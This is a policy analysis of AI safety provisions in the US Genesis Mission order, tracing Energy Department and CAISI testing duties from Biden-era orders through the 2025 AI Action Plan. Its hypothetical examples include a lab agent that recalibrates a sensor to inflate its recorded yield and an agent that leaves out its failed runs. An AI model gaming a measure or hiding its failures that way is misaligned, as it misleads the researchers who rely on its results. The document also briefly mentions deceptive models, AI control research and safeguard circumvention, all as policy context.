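# AI safety provisions in the Genesis Mission, and what is missing

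## What the Genesis Mission is and what the Energy Department did on AI safety before it

The Genesis Mission is a United States government programme to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) (hereafter "the order"). The Department of Energy runs the programme. It owns 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from particle physics to nuclear weapons design, and contractors manage nearly all of them. The Department's launch announcement, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), set the goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The Department expected to draw on roughly 40,000 of its scientists, engineers and technical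 staff, as well as companies and universities.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for carrying out the programme within the Department. The order lets him hand daily operations to a senior political appointee, and on launch day he chose Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science. The White House science office provides general leadership. Its head, Michael Kratsios, who is also Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, brings in other agencies and issues guidance to keep the programme in line with national objectives. McKenzie (2025) noted in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* that the order itself committed no funding.

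Wright and Gil have to build the American Science and Security Platform (the Platform). It starts with the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud machines, which the Department is to use to train scientific foundation models, large models that learn from a broad body of data and then serve many tasks within a field. Much of the training data will come from federal scientific datasets, which the White House describes as the largest such collection in the world. AI agents, programs that carry out a string of steps without a person directing each one, will then explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate research work. The Platform also includes tools for AI-directed experiments and manufacturing. Gil called the whole "one closed-loop system". In practice, a model would propose a material, a robotic laboratory would make and measure it, and the measurement would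 go back to the model.

Biotechnology and nuclear energy are on the order's opening list of fields, so some of these models will be trained on subjects in which a correct answer can do harm, and some of the agents will handle real equipment.

### Four terms and five questions

A national laboratory might train a chemistry model and build an agent on it to run a robotic synthesis line. People may have quite different safety concerns about this system, and federal documents often don't distinguish between them.

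Model evaluation means testing the model. Chemists might test its scientific accuracy by comparing the yields it predicts with yields from experiments that were not in its training data. They might test for dangerous capabilities by asking it for a route to a nerve agent and judging how much the answer would help a novice. They might also test for unwanted behaviour by checking whether an AI agent logs its failed runs or leaves them out. The purpose of an evaluation matters because a laboratory can test accuracy thoroughly and learn nothing about dangerous capabilities or unwanted behaviour.

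Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If the laboratory tells its agent to raise the yield of a battery electrolyte, and the agent instead recalibrates the sensor because that raises the recorded yield with less effort, the agent is misaligned, even though nobody has misused it or broken into it. The order uses the word "alignment" only once, in requiring the yearly update of the Mission's list of scientific challenges to reflect the administration's research and development priorities. The nearest term in current federal policy is "steerability", which the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.

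A misuse safeguard stops people from using a model to do harm. The laboratory could remove data on nerve agents from the training set, train the model to refuse certain requests, or limit access to chemists whose identity and purpose it has checked. These measures differ considerably in strength. Refusal training offers little protection once outsiders can download and retrain a model, while filtering the data at least leaves the model without the knowledge.

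AI security protects the model, its data and its computers from theft and attack. For example, the laboratory might keep the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, on an isolated network where a foreign intelligence service can't copy them. In NSPM-11, the White House describes this protection using the standard computer security terms confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The most important distinction for reading the Genesis documents is between AI security and the other three terms. A perfectly secure model can still give an authorised user a synthesis route or falsify a yield. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in Washington's attention since 2023 from AI safety (for example, encoding alignment with human values) to AI security (for example, protecting AI from cyberattacks).

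Five questions follow from these terms, and they apply to every document in the Genesis programme:

1. Does it require tests for dangerous capabilities or unwanted behaviour?
2. Does it fund alignment research?
3. Does it require misuse safeguards?
4. Does it give a part to CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation?
5. Does it require anyone to report incidents, or to stop work when something goes wrong?

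The verbs are deliberately strict because a required test needs staff, a date and someone to receive the result, while a call for trustworthy AI needs none of these. CAISI is on the list because it is the federal centre for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. According to the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and made it the industry's main government contact for AI testing and research.

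### The Department's duties under Executive Order 14110

The Energy Department had written duties on several of these points before Genesis. President Joe Biden set out some of them on 30 October 2023 in Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.1(b) gave the Energy Secretary 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to produce a plan for AI model evaluation tools and AI testbeds. The order defined a testbed as a facility or mechanism equipped for rigorous, transparent and replicable testing. The Secretary also had to carry out the plan as far as the law and available appropriations allowed.

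The section required the tools, at a minimum, to measure whether an AI system could produce outputs that posed a threat in six areas: nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy security. The tools also had to work for "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do, so a tool that suited only the models of 2023 would have failed the requirement. The Department also had to develop guardrails that reduced these risks. It could do all this solely to guard against the threats, evidently because testing how well a model designs weapons is close to weapons research. Biden told the Department to consult private AI laboratories, academics, civil society and outside evaluators as appropriate, and to use existing solutions where it could.

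The order therefore required the Department to build tests for dangerous capabilities and safeguards against misuse, but it included no comparable instruction on unwanted behaviour. This is a little surprising, because the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covers models that could evade human control through deception or obfuscation. The six areas the Department had to cover "at a minimum" all concern outputs that might threaten the outside world, so none of them covers an agent that hides its failed runs. The Department was free to go beyond the list but was not required to.

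The Department also shared duties with other agencies. NIST had to coordinate with the Energy Secretary in making testing environments available to developers and in writing guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to draw out harmful outputs or undesirable behaviour. The Secretary of Homeland Security had to consult the Energy Secretary on how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Energy Secretary also had a consulting role in setting the threshold at which companies had to report a model to the government. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, that threshold was 10^26 computing operations for models in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The rule therefore covered biology models at a thousandth of the computing, which shows that the drafters were already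 treating specialised science models as a separate risk.

The shared duty most relevant to Genesis concerned security reviews of federal data. Under section 4.7 of Biden's order, the federal Chief Data Officer Council, again in consultation with the Energy Secretary, had 270 days to write initial guidelines for these reviews. Agencies then had 180 days to review every dataset in their inventories and address the most serious chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks that releasing the data could create, such as someone using it to train AI systems. Two years later, the Genesis Mission made training AI on federal datasets its central method.

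### The 2024 memorandum and classified testing

Executive Order 14110 also called for a national security memorandum, which Biden (2024) issued on 24 October 2024 as the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). It divided the testing of frontier models among agencies. The AI Safety Institute became the main contact for companies and led voluntary, unclassified testing before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and systems' capacity to act autonomously. Biden gave the Energy Department the lead on nuclear risk.

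That split has a practical reason, which is that examiners must know the right answer to judge a model's answer about a weapon, and in this field the answers are secret. The job therefore went mainly to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. Biden directed the NNSA to "seek to develop" the ability to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risk, in close coordination with the AI Safety Institute and the National Security Agency.

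The memorandum also describes something like a standing test facility. NNSA would maintain computers for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used restricted data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. It would write and update automated evaluations, and build an interface for human experts to attack models directly. It would also prepare the legal and technical means to bring models into the facility quickly, including government models, company models, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Department had to finish its initial evaluation within 30 days of a frontier model reaching NNSA at the right classification level. Testers had to examine the model as received and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training that can bring out abilities the released version does not show.

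Biden also ordered work on chemical and biological threats. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had to agree on a roadmap for classified evaluations in those areas, including ways to ensure that nobody mistook the tests for offensive weapons development. The Energy Department then had to open a pilot project with the expertise and facilities to run such tests. The deadlines below are counted from the day Biden signed.

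| Task for the Energy Department | Days allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to test models for nuclear and radiological risk | 120 | 21 February 2025 |
| Initial nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
| Joint roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations | 210 | 22 May 2025 |
| Pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests | 270 | 21 July 2025 |
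| First yearly assessment of nuclear and radiological results, for the President | 270 | 21 July 2025 |

Every one of these dates came after Biden had left office, so the Trump administration would decide how much of the work got done.

The duties also had a gap unrelated to the change of president. Biden required the government to test models quickly, but developers did not have to submit them, and NNSA's 30-day deadline started only when it received a model. Agencies had to share test results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. The yearly assessment for the President had to summarise the findings, recommend whether corrective action was necessary and, unusually, state whether the government's own testing methods were adequate. These rules did not require anyone to report accidents, and they gave neither NNSA nor the Institute the power to stop a release.

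Two less prominent clauses matter for Genesis. In one, Biden told the Energy Department and seven other bodies to prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness, including interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish how software behaves. This is closer to alignment research than anything Executive Order 14110 assigned to the Department, although the clause specified no funding. The other clause applied to agencies that developed dual-use foundation models, trained them substantially on biological or chemical data and made them available to the public. Once the AI Safety Institute had published its biological and chemical safety guidance, those agencies had to incorporate it into their own practice "as appropriate and feasible". This was a heavily qualified misuse rule for government-made science models, which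 the Platform is meant to produce.

The Department of Energy welcomed the assignment in *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), which listed seven activities under the memorandum, starting with testing frontier models. Most of the others were about expansion, including large computing facilities for frontier AI, faster permits, and hiring, so testing was the smaller part of the Department's plan even under Biden.

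### TRAINS and the link to the AI Safety Institute

On 20 November 2024, less than a month after the memorandum, the AI Safety Institute announced a taskforce to connect the agencies that now had testing duties. It was called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The Institute chaired it, and the founding members were the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories.

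Only three laboratories design nuclear weapons, so most of the ten member laboratories were civilian. Members agreed to share expertise, equipment and other resources, jointly develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks, and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The subjects extended far beyond NNSA's nuclear remit to chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

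Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one of the ten, sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Baweja described the taskforce as a chance for AI safety experts to evaluate models before deployment and find out whether anyone could use them for harm. Hodas hoped that exploring new models' strengths and weaknesses would show which safeguards they might need.

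Before Genesis, TRAINS was the clearest yes to the fourth of the five questions, because it brought laboratory staff and the Institute together in a group led by the Institute. But the arrangement was limited: the announcement set no budget or deadlines and did not specify what would happen if a joint assessment went badly.

### FASST, the forerunner

While it took on these duties, the Department was also seeking support for a large AI programme of its own, the recently announced Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST). In its statement on the memorandum, the Department said that FASST would bring together all 17 laboratories, universities and companies to develop scientific AI systems more powerful than any others in the world, for use in research, energy and national security.

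A year later, the Genesis launch announcement promised a similar "integrated discovery platform" from the same 17 laboratories, with energy, discovery science and national security as its three main challenges. The idea of a single national AI system built on the laboratories' data and supercomputers therefore predates the Trump administration. The two administrations seem to have disagreed much more about what should accompany such a system than about the idea itself.

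It is harder to establish how large a part safety played in FASST. The October 2024 statement mentions the initiative alongside the testing duties, but it gives no funding figure for FASST and does not divide it into strands of work, so it doesn't show whether safe and trustworthy AI was a pillar in its own right. A bill from the same year offers indirect evidence. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* argued for a "dedicated, focused, and centralized AI program" at the Department. Its findings cited the Department's unrivalled scientific datasets, its existing AI models, and the work on testbeds that section 4.1(b) of Executive Order 14110 had assigned to it. In 2024, the Department's testing role was therefore part of the argument for giving it a large AI programme. It was no longer part of that argument when Genesis launched. The Department's November 2025 announcement uses the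 word "safety" once, in reference to the nuclear stockpile.

### What remained after January 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110. He did so through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists it among 78 revoked actions. Three days later he signed a replacement policy, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The Energy Department later named that policy as one of the foundations of Genesis.

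The revocation ended every duty that rested on Executive Order 14110 alone. The Department no longer had to maintain tools for the six threat areas, ensure that they kept pace with the next models, or develop guardrails. The requirement for agencies to review the security of federal data lapsed as well. If the Chief Data Officer Council took the full 270 days over its guidelines, those reviews were due on 22 January 2025, two days after the revocation. Agencies that were still working on their reviews no longer had to finish them. Any agency that had already finished would have had its results available when the Genesis Mission began to gather datasets.

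The Department's existing tools and testbeds remained after the legal duty ended. In Executive Order 14148, the White House told two senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". That made it possible for the Department to keep using them.

Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, outlasted Executive Order 14110. It wasn't on the list of 78, although Trump ordered his National Security Advisor to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. NSM-25 remained in force for more than a year after that review, until Trump rescinded it and replaced it with NSPM-11, which the Congressional Research Service dates to 5 June 2026. So when Trump launched Genesis, NNSA's duty to test frontier models for nuclear risk was still formally in force, as was the rule on biological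 and chemical models that agencies develop themselves.

Those obligations have since disappeared, at least from public view. In NSPM-11, the White House directs the Energy Secretary to use the Genesis Mission to develop AI for national security missions and to help willing companies protect their technology, which may include joint red-team exercises. It assigns the task of submitting standard methods for testing and evaluation to the Secretary of War, acting through the National Security Agency, and to the Director of National Intelligence. The public text contains no successor to NNSA's nuclear testing duty. That duty may continue in secret, since the memorandum provided for a classified annex by early September 2026, and nuclear testing is the sort of subject it would cover. One research duty survived in altered form. Agencies must prioritize research that makes AI reliable, robust, steerable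 and controllable "in fulfillment of mission requirements". This has some value because steerability is close to alignment, but it ties the research to the agencies' own needs, whereas Biden had wanted to advance the field in general.

The TRAINS taskforce continues under CAISI, with participants from more than ten agencies, according to a note NIST added in May 2026 to the taskforce's founding announcement.

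The memorandum's reporting system doesn't let outsiders check what NNSA achieved by the 2025 deadlines. Biden had the yearly assessment sent to the President and required no public version, so outsiders can't tell from that system whether the first assessment was written, how many models NNSA had tested by then, or whether the chemical and biological pilot opened. The Energy Department's main web page on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), still describes adversarial testing against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and AI testbeds under construction. That is weak evidence that the work continues, because the page dates from November 2024. Staff modified it in May 2026, and it now opens with a paragraph on Genesis, but the passage on testing may be left over from the Biden years.

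## The AI Action Plan of July 2025 and its safety provisions

In January 2025, Trump replaced Biden's AI policy with Executive Order 14179, which also directed his staff to write an action plan. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* ("the Plan") on 23 July 2025, four months before Genesis. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists the Plan's authors as Michael Kratsios, who now provides general leadership of Genesis; David Sacks, Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser.

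The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the Plan. McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* describes them as nonbinding policy goals. An agency can ignore one without breaking the law, so on a strict reading of the five questions, nothing in the Plan counts as a requirement. But agency heads tend to listen to the president who appointed them, and the recommendations show what the administration thought worth doing about risk.

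### The case for speed

The plan's argument starts from competition. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio write that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. They compare the contest to the space race, and they expect winning it to bring new materials, medicines, energy sources, and forms of media and scholarship, all at about the same time. On this view, delay does more harm than it would with an ordinary technology, because a rival who pulled ahead could also set the standards.

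The AI Action Plan describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It recommends that agencies find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and that they consider a state's AI laws when awarding discretionary AI funding. It also calls for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations, in case any of them burdens innovation.

A less familiar argument for safety work in the Plan is that trust speeds up adoption. The White House considers slow adoption by large organisations, such as hospitals, a bigger bottleneck than any shortage of models, and attributes it partly to distrust of the technology and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk mitigation. A hospital that can't tell whether a diagnostic model is reliable will probably not buy it, so testing the model would speed up adoption. The Plan also supports safety work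 for national security reasons, and its introduction closes with a promise to prevent misuse and theft, and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

### Why the administration dropped the word "safety"

By July 2025, members of the administration had spent months explaining why they didn't want "safety" as a heading. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vice President Vance (2025) told delegates on 11 February that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He thought conferences on new technology were usually too averse to risk. He argued that restrictions on AI would paralyse a promising technology and protect the companies already at the top, so governments should ask who benefits when an incumbent requests a safety rule. He also recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, and promised that American AI would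 be free from ideological bias.

The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, opens with Vance's line that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He was more careful at the end of the speech, saying that safety concerns would not all "go out the window, but focus matters".

Vance's point about incumbents has some force as an argument against costly rules for developers, since a large company can spread the cost of compliance over far more revenue than a start-up can. It hardly applies to tests the government runs with its own staff or to alignment research in a national laboratory, and the administration kept a government testing centre.

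Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason when he announced at a gala in Washington on 3 June 2025 that he was turning the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. According to The Georgetown Dish's *Washington Dresses Up for AI*, he called AI safety "sort of an opinion-based model" and said that the Commerce Department was "the standards department". He also described CAISI as a place where people would go voluntarily, according to *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), published by the gala's host, Washington AI Network. In the official announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security".

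Lutnick's contrast between opinions and standards is weak, because someone who writes a safety standard still has to decide how much help with a pathogen is too much, and measurement alone can't settle that.

CAISI's duties changed less than the speeches would suggest. Like the Institute before it, CAISI leads voluntary, unclassified tests, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list no longer includes autonomy, which Biden's memorandum had also listed. The words "such as" leave room for it, but a centre told to look for demonstrable risks would naturally begin with cyberattacks. In mid-2025 it was much easier to demonstrate that a model could help with a cyberattack than that people might lose control of a model.

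Other duties have a competitive purpose. CAISI compares American systems with those of adversaries and represents the country abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". It also tests adversaries' systems for backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour, but this duty does not cover American models. After the centre's second renaming, in 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the list of duties almost word for word.

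Observers disagreed about what the first renaming meant. Carvao (2025) read it as a pivot away from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability, towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie's response for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, was more hopeful and described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie's reading fits better for weapons and cyberattacks, because the testing duties survived almost intact. On priorities, Carvao's is better supported, given the new competitive duties and the missing item on autonomy.

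### What the Plan recommends

The Plan's safety actions are spread across its three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international security. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial full-text copy in a database of AI policy documents, shows which agency is assigned which action.

The section on interpretability begins by conceding that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. The White House recommends a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Besides interpretability, the programme would cover two subjects:

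- AI control, which usually means limits and monitoring that still work if the model pursues the wrong goal.
- Adversarial robustness, a model's ability to behave as intended when someone feeds it inputs designed to make it fail.

This is close to alignment research. For the laboratory agent that recalibrates a sensor to raise its recorded yield, interpretability research might reveal that the agent is tracking the recorded yield and not the real one, and control research might keep it away from the sensor. The White House justifies the programme on military grounds, saying that unpredictable models are hard to use where lives are at stake. It never calls the work "alignment". In the Plan, it uses that word for a model's behaviour only when it recommends that CAISI check Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points".

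The Energy Department has no role in the DARPA programme, but it would help coordinate a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, use control and security flaws.

The Department has a larger role in evaluation. It would work with NIST and NSF to support the science of measuring and evaluating models, and with NSF to invest in testbeds. The purpose of testbeds has changed since 2023, when Biden's were meant for rigorous testing, alongside the tools for the six threat areas. The Plan's testbeds are for piloting AI in real settings, such as farming, transport and health care, and for helping researchers bring new systems to market. A hospital pilot might still catch a dangerous error in a dosing model, but it wouldn't show whether a chemistry model could explain how to make a nerve agent, which the Plan doesn't direct the Department to test.

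In the Plan's section on national security, the White House recommends that CAISI test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, together with their developers and with agencies that understand cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. The Energy Department is the obvious partner for the nuclear part, but the Plan does not name the Department or NNSA for it, and it sets no deadline like the 30-day one in Biden's memorandum, which was then still in force. The White House argues that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in American models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. Testing these models therefore produces intelligence about future foreign ones, which is useful even to an official who cares only about the AI race.

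The AI Action Plan comes closest to regulation in its biosecurity provisions. A person who wants to build a pathogen with a model's help still needs the genetic material, and may order it from a company that synthesises DNA. Screening means that the company compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. The Plan calls for every institution with federal research funding to use only providers that do both robustly. It also calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", which is unusual in a document about reducing regulation.

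Screening happens when a design is about to be made physical, so it can stop an order even if the design came from an open-weight model whose refusals someone had trained away. It does not address the models or the data used to train them. Elsewhere in the Plan, the White House suggests sequencing the genomes of life on federal lands, partly to train future biological models. It also asks for quality standards for biological data and for secure computing environments at NSF and the Energy Department, where researchers could use restricted federal data. The Plan does not revive the reviews in which agencies had to check whether releasing a dataset might help someone make a weapon.

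The Plan treats incidents mostly as a cybersecurity matter. Agencies would add AI to their response teams' playbooks, and the Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre to share threat information with operators of critical infrastructure. The Plan does not require laboratories to report misbehaving agents, nor does it give any official the power to halt a project.

The table compares these actions with the findings of the Wilson Center, which counted only progress it could verify publicly. "Not discussed" means the Wilson Center's article gives no finding on the action, so agencies may or may not have carried it out.

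| Recommended action | Lead | Part for the Energy Department or CAISI | Public status at 27 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme on interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA | CAISI collaborates | Not discussed |
| Priority for these subjects in the national AI research plan | White House science office | None | Not discussed |
| Hackathon to test AI systems | Several agencies and academic partners | Both help to coordinate | Not discussed |
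| Guidelines for agencies' own evaluations | NIST | CAISI contributes | Not discussed |
| Science of measuring and evaluating models | NIST, Energy, NSF and other science agencies | Energy shares the lead | Not discussed |
| Meetings on evaluation, at least twice a year | CAISI | CAISI convenes them | Not discussed |
| Testbeds for piloting AI systems | Energy and NSF | Energy invests | NSF has funded testbeds; the article mentions none from Energy |
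| Measurement science through the NIST AI Consortium | Commerce | None | Not discussed |
| Tests of frontier models for national-security risks | CAISI | CAISI leads | CAISI is publishing evaluations, but the article lists none of an American model |
| Tests of adversaries' AI systems | CAISI | CAISI leads | Evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2; preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 |
| Upkeep of national-security evaluations | CAISI, security agencies and research institutions | CAISI collaborates | Not discussed |
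| Recruitment of leading AI researchers | None named | Both recruit | Not discussed |
| Enforced screening of orders for genetic material | None named | None | No new government-wide rule found |
| Data sharing between synthesis companies | White House science office | None | No mechanism found |
| AI in incident-response standards and playbooks | NIST for standards; none named for playbooks | CAISI contributes and advises | Not discussed |
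| Threat-sharing centre for critical infrastructure | Homeland Security | CAISI collaborates | Not discussed |

Of the 103 recommendations, the Wilson Center counted seven with a completed public output, 54 that agencies had partly implemented, nine in progress and 33 that it could not verify. It found that agencies did best on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document, and less well on those that needed money or sustained cooperation between agencies. The safety actions seem to follow that pattern.

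CAISI's publications show that it is actively testing models. But all three models that the Wilson Center lists are Chinese, so outsiders can't learn from these publications about the dangerous capabilities of American models, which were supposed to be a priority under the "preview" argument. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

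The Plan's strictest recommendation is on biosecurity, the area that shows the least progress. A 2024 screening framework still applies to federally funded life science and relies on providers to attest that they follow the rules. The White House had said it wanted to replace this arrangement. The Wilson Center adds that some of the work may not be public.

### Supporters and critics

The table makes it hard to call the whole Plan simply accelerationist, meaning that it aims for faster AI and treats caution as an obstacle. People often describe it that way, and the title and introduction support them, but several groups that work on AI risk saw at the time that this reading was incomplete. LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote that guarding against weapons risks from frontier models should be a bipartisan priority, and judged each of the three interpretability actions useful. The Federation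 of American Scientists recognised proposals like its own in the Plan's agenda for research and evaluation.

The free-market R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* also endorsed the emphasis on evaluating risks in frontier models. Christopher Covino, a researcher at the policy institute IAPS, found it promising that the White House saw security as a condition of innovation. His examples, such as standards for high-security data centres, are mostly about AI security rather than how models behave.

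Critics said the provisions left too much out or were a secondary priority. The American Enterprise Institute's commentary *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published five days after the Plan, puts interpretability and model behaviour at the top of a list of "high-stakes gaps". Calling interpretability a gap is too strong, since the Plan has a whole section on it. A fairer criticism is that the section has no budget or deadline.

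The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, made the more relevant criticism that the executive orders issued with the Plan had specific targets, actors and timelines, but it was unclear how agencies would implement many of the other recommendations. The orders that July covered data-centre permits and AI exports, while interpretability and biosecurity were covered only by recommendations. A year later, GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* put Genesis first among the six most significant initiatives since the Plan, and none of the six was a programme on frontier-model risk. Defenders of the Plan can reply that CAISI went ahead with its evaluations without an order of its own. That is a reasonable answer for testing, but not for biosecurity, where enforcement needs somebody with authority.

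The complaint about money is correct in that the plan gives no sum for any of its safety actions. But only Congress can appropriate funds, so the lack of figures is weak evidence of the White House's intent. Carvao therefore asked Congress to authorise and fund CAISI permanently. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) had a draft bill that would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST within 60 days of enactment. A permanent centre would be harder for a future secretary to remake by announcement, though it would still need a yearly budget.

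Others doubted that tests without legal force could achieve much. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that CAISI can't issue regulations, but thought its findings could lead to regulations later, especially if those findings exposed risks that existing rules already cover. The Plan suggests that regulators explore "over time" using evaluations when they apply existing law.

*One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) says that rapid advances in cyber and autonomous capabilities had made the Plan's emphasis on national security look prescient, but that the White House's response to security vulnerabilities had departed from the Plan. In one such response, according to the Wilson Center, the administration used a temporary export control in June 2026 to restrict foreigners' access to an Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways around its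 safeguards.

### The Plan beside the Genesis order

Trump's November 2025 order launching Genesis mentions the Plan once, crediting it with recognising "the need to invest in AI-enabled science to accelerate scientific advancement". This refers to a single section with four recommendations, none of which concerns safety: automated laboratories that researchers can use through the cloud, long-term support for focused research organisations, incentives to publish datasets, and disclosure of the data that federally funded researchers use with AI. On the next page of the Plan, the White House warns that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". The order contains no such warning and does not mention CAISI, interpretability or tests for weapons knowledge.

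The Plan therefore contains far more safety provisions than the order, partly because the Plan covers the whole government and the order sets up one programme. The order also describes itself as a step in carrying out the Plan, so it cancelled none of the Plan's recommendations. Unlike the Plan, the order has legal force. The Energy Secretary must meet its requirements on cybersecurity and on vetting the Platform's users, and vetting can help prevent misuse.

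Still, the separation began in the Plan, which assigned interpretability research to DARPA and frontier testing to CAISI, and brought in the Energy Department mainly for laboratories, data and testbeds. The White House then built a national programme, Genesis, on the Plan's section about science. The safety work stayed with other agencies and would reach Genesis only if someone in the Department chose to bring it in.

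## What the Genesis order of November 2025 says and omits

The five-page Executive Order 14363 consists mostly of tasks for Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. It does not require either of them to test models for dangerous capabilities or unwanted behaviour, fund alignment research, work with CAISI, or report AI systems that misbehave. The order does offer some protection against misuse by requiring Wright to set up vetting for the Platform's users, and it contains a good deal on AI security.

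### The seven sections

In section 1, the White House describes a "race for global technology dominance" in AI and compares the programme to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Section 2 puts Wright in charge of "setting priorities" within his Department. He could therefore make safety testing a priority without a new order, though nothing in the section prompts him to.

Section 3, on the Platform, requires the Secretary of Energy to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version on at least one scientific challenge by 21 August 2026, 270 days after the signing. The order attaches no safety condition to this demonstration, so it could succeed even if no one had tested the models for dangerous capabilities.

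Under section 4, Wright had 60 days to propose at least 20 challenges, and Kratsios then had 30 days to review them and coordinate a longer list with other agencies. The fellowships in section 5 are for applying AI to the fields on that list, so the list affects alignment research. A doctoral student who wanted to find out why a chemistry agent leaves out its failed runs would have trouble qualifying unless an agency had first proposed that problem as a challenge. Agencies may propose additions, but none has to propose this one.

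Section 5 requires Kratsios to convene "relevant and interested agencies" through the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across the government. The Commerce Department could send someone from CAISI to these meetings, but the order gives the centre no task there.

Section 6, "Evaluation and Reporting", requires Wright to report to the President each year on the programme's progress. The report must cover the Platform's "operational status and capabilities", the links between laboratories, the users, the research results, the partnerships with companies, and any powers or help the Department still needs. Wright could mention a dangerous capability under the first heading, but the phrase more naturally means what the Platform can do for researchers. The first report is due by 24 November 2026. It goes through Kratsios and the White House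 budget office. Wright doesn't have to send it to Congress, and Holland & Knight (2025) noted that the order gives Congress no formal role.

### Counting the words

A count of whole words in the order's text and headings gives much the same picture.

| Term | Uses | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| safety, misuse | 0 | |
| Commerce, NIST, CAISI | 0 | "Commercialization" appears twice, about inventions and partnerships |
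| risk | 2 | "Risk-based" cybersecurity measures for adding datasets, and "risk-based" security measures at other agencies |
| alignment | 1 | The yearly update of the challenges to match the administration's research priorities |
| aligned, aligning | 4 | Agencies' programmes and research matching the Mission or national objectives |
| evaluation | 1 | The title of section 6 |
| evaluate | 1 | AI agents that "evaluate experimental outcomes" |
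| security | 9 | Includes two uses in the Platform's name; "cybersecurity" appears another four times |

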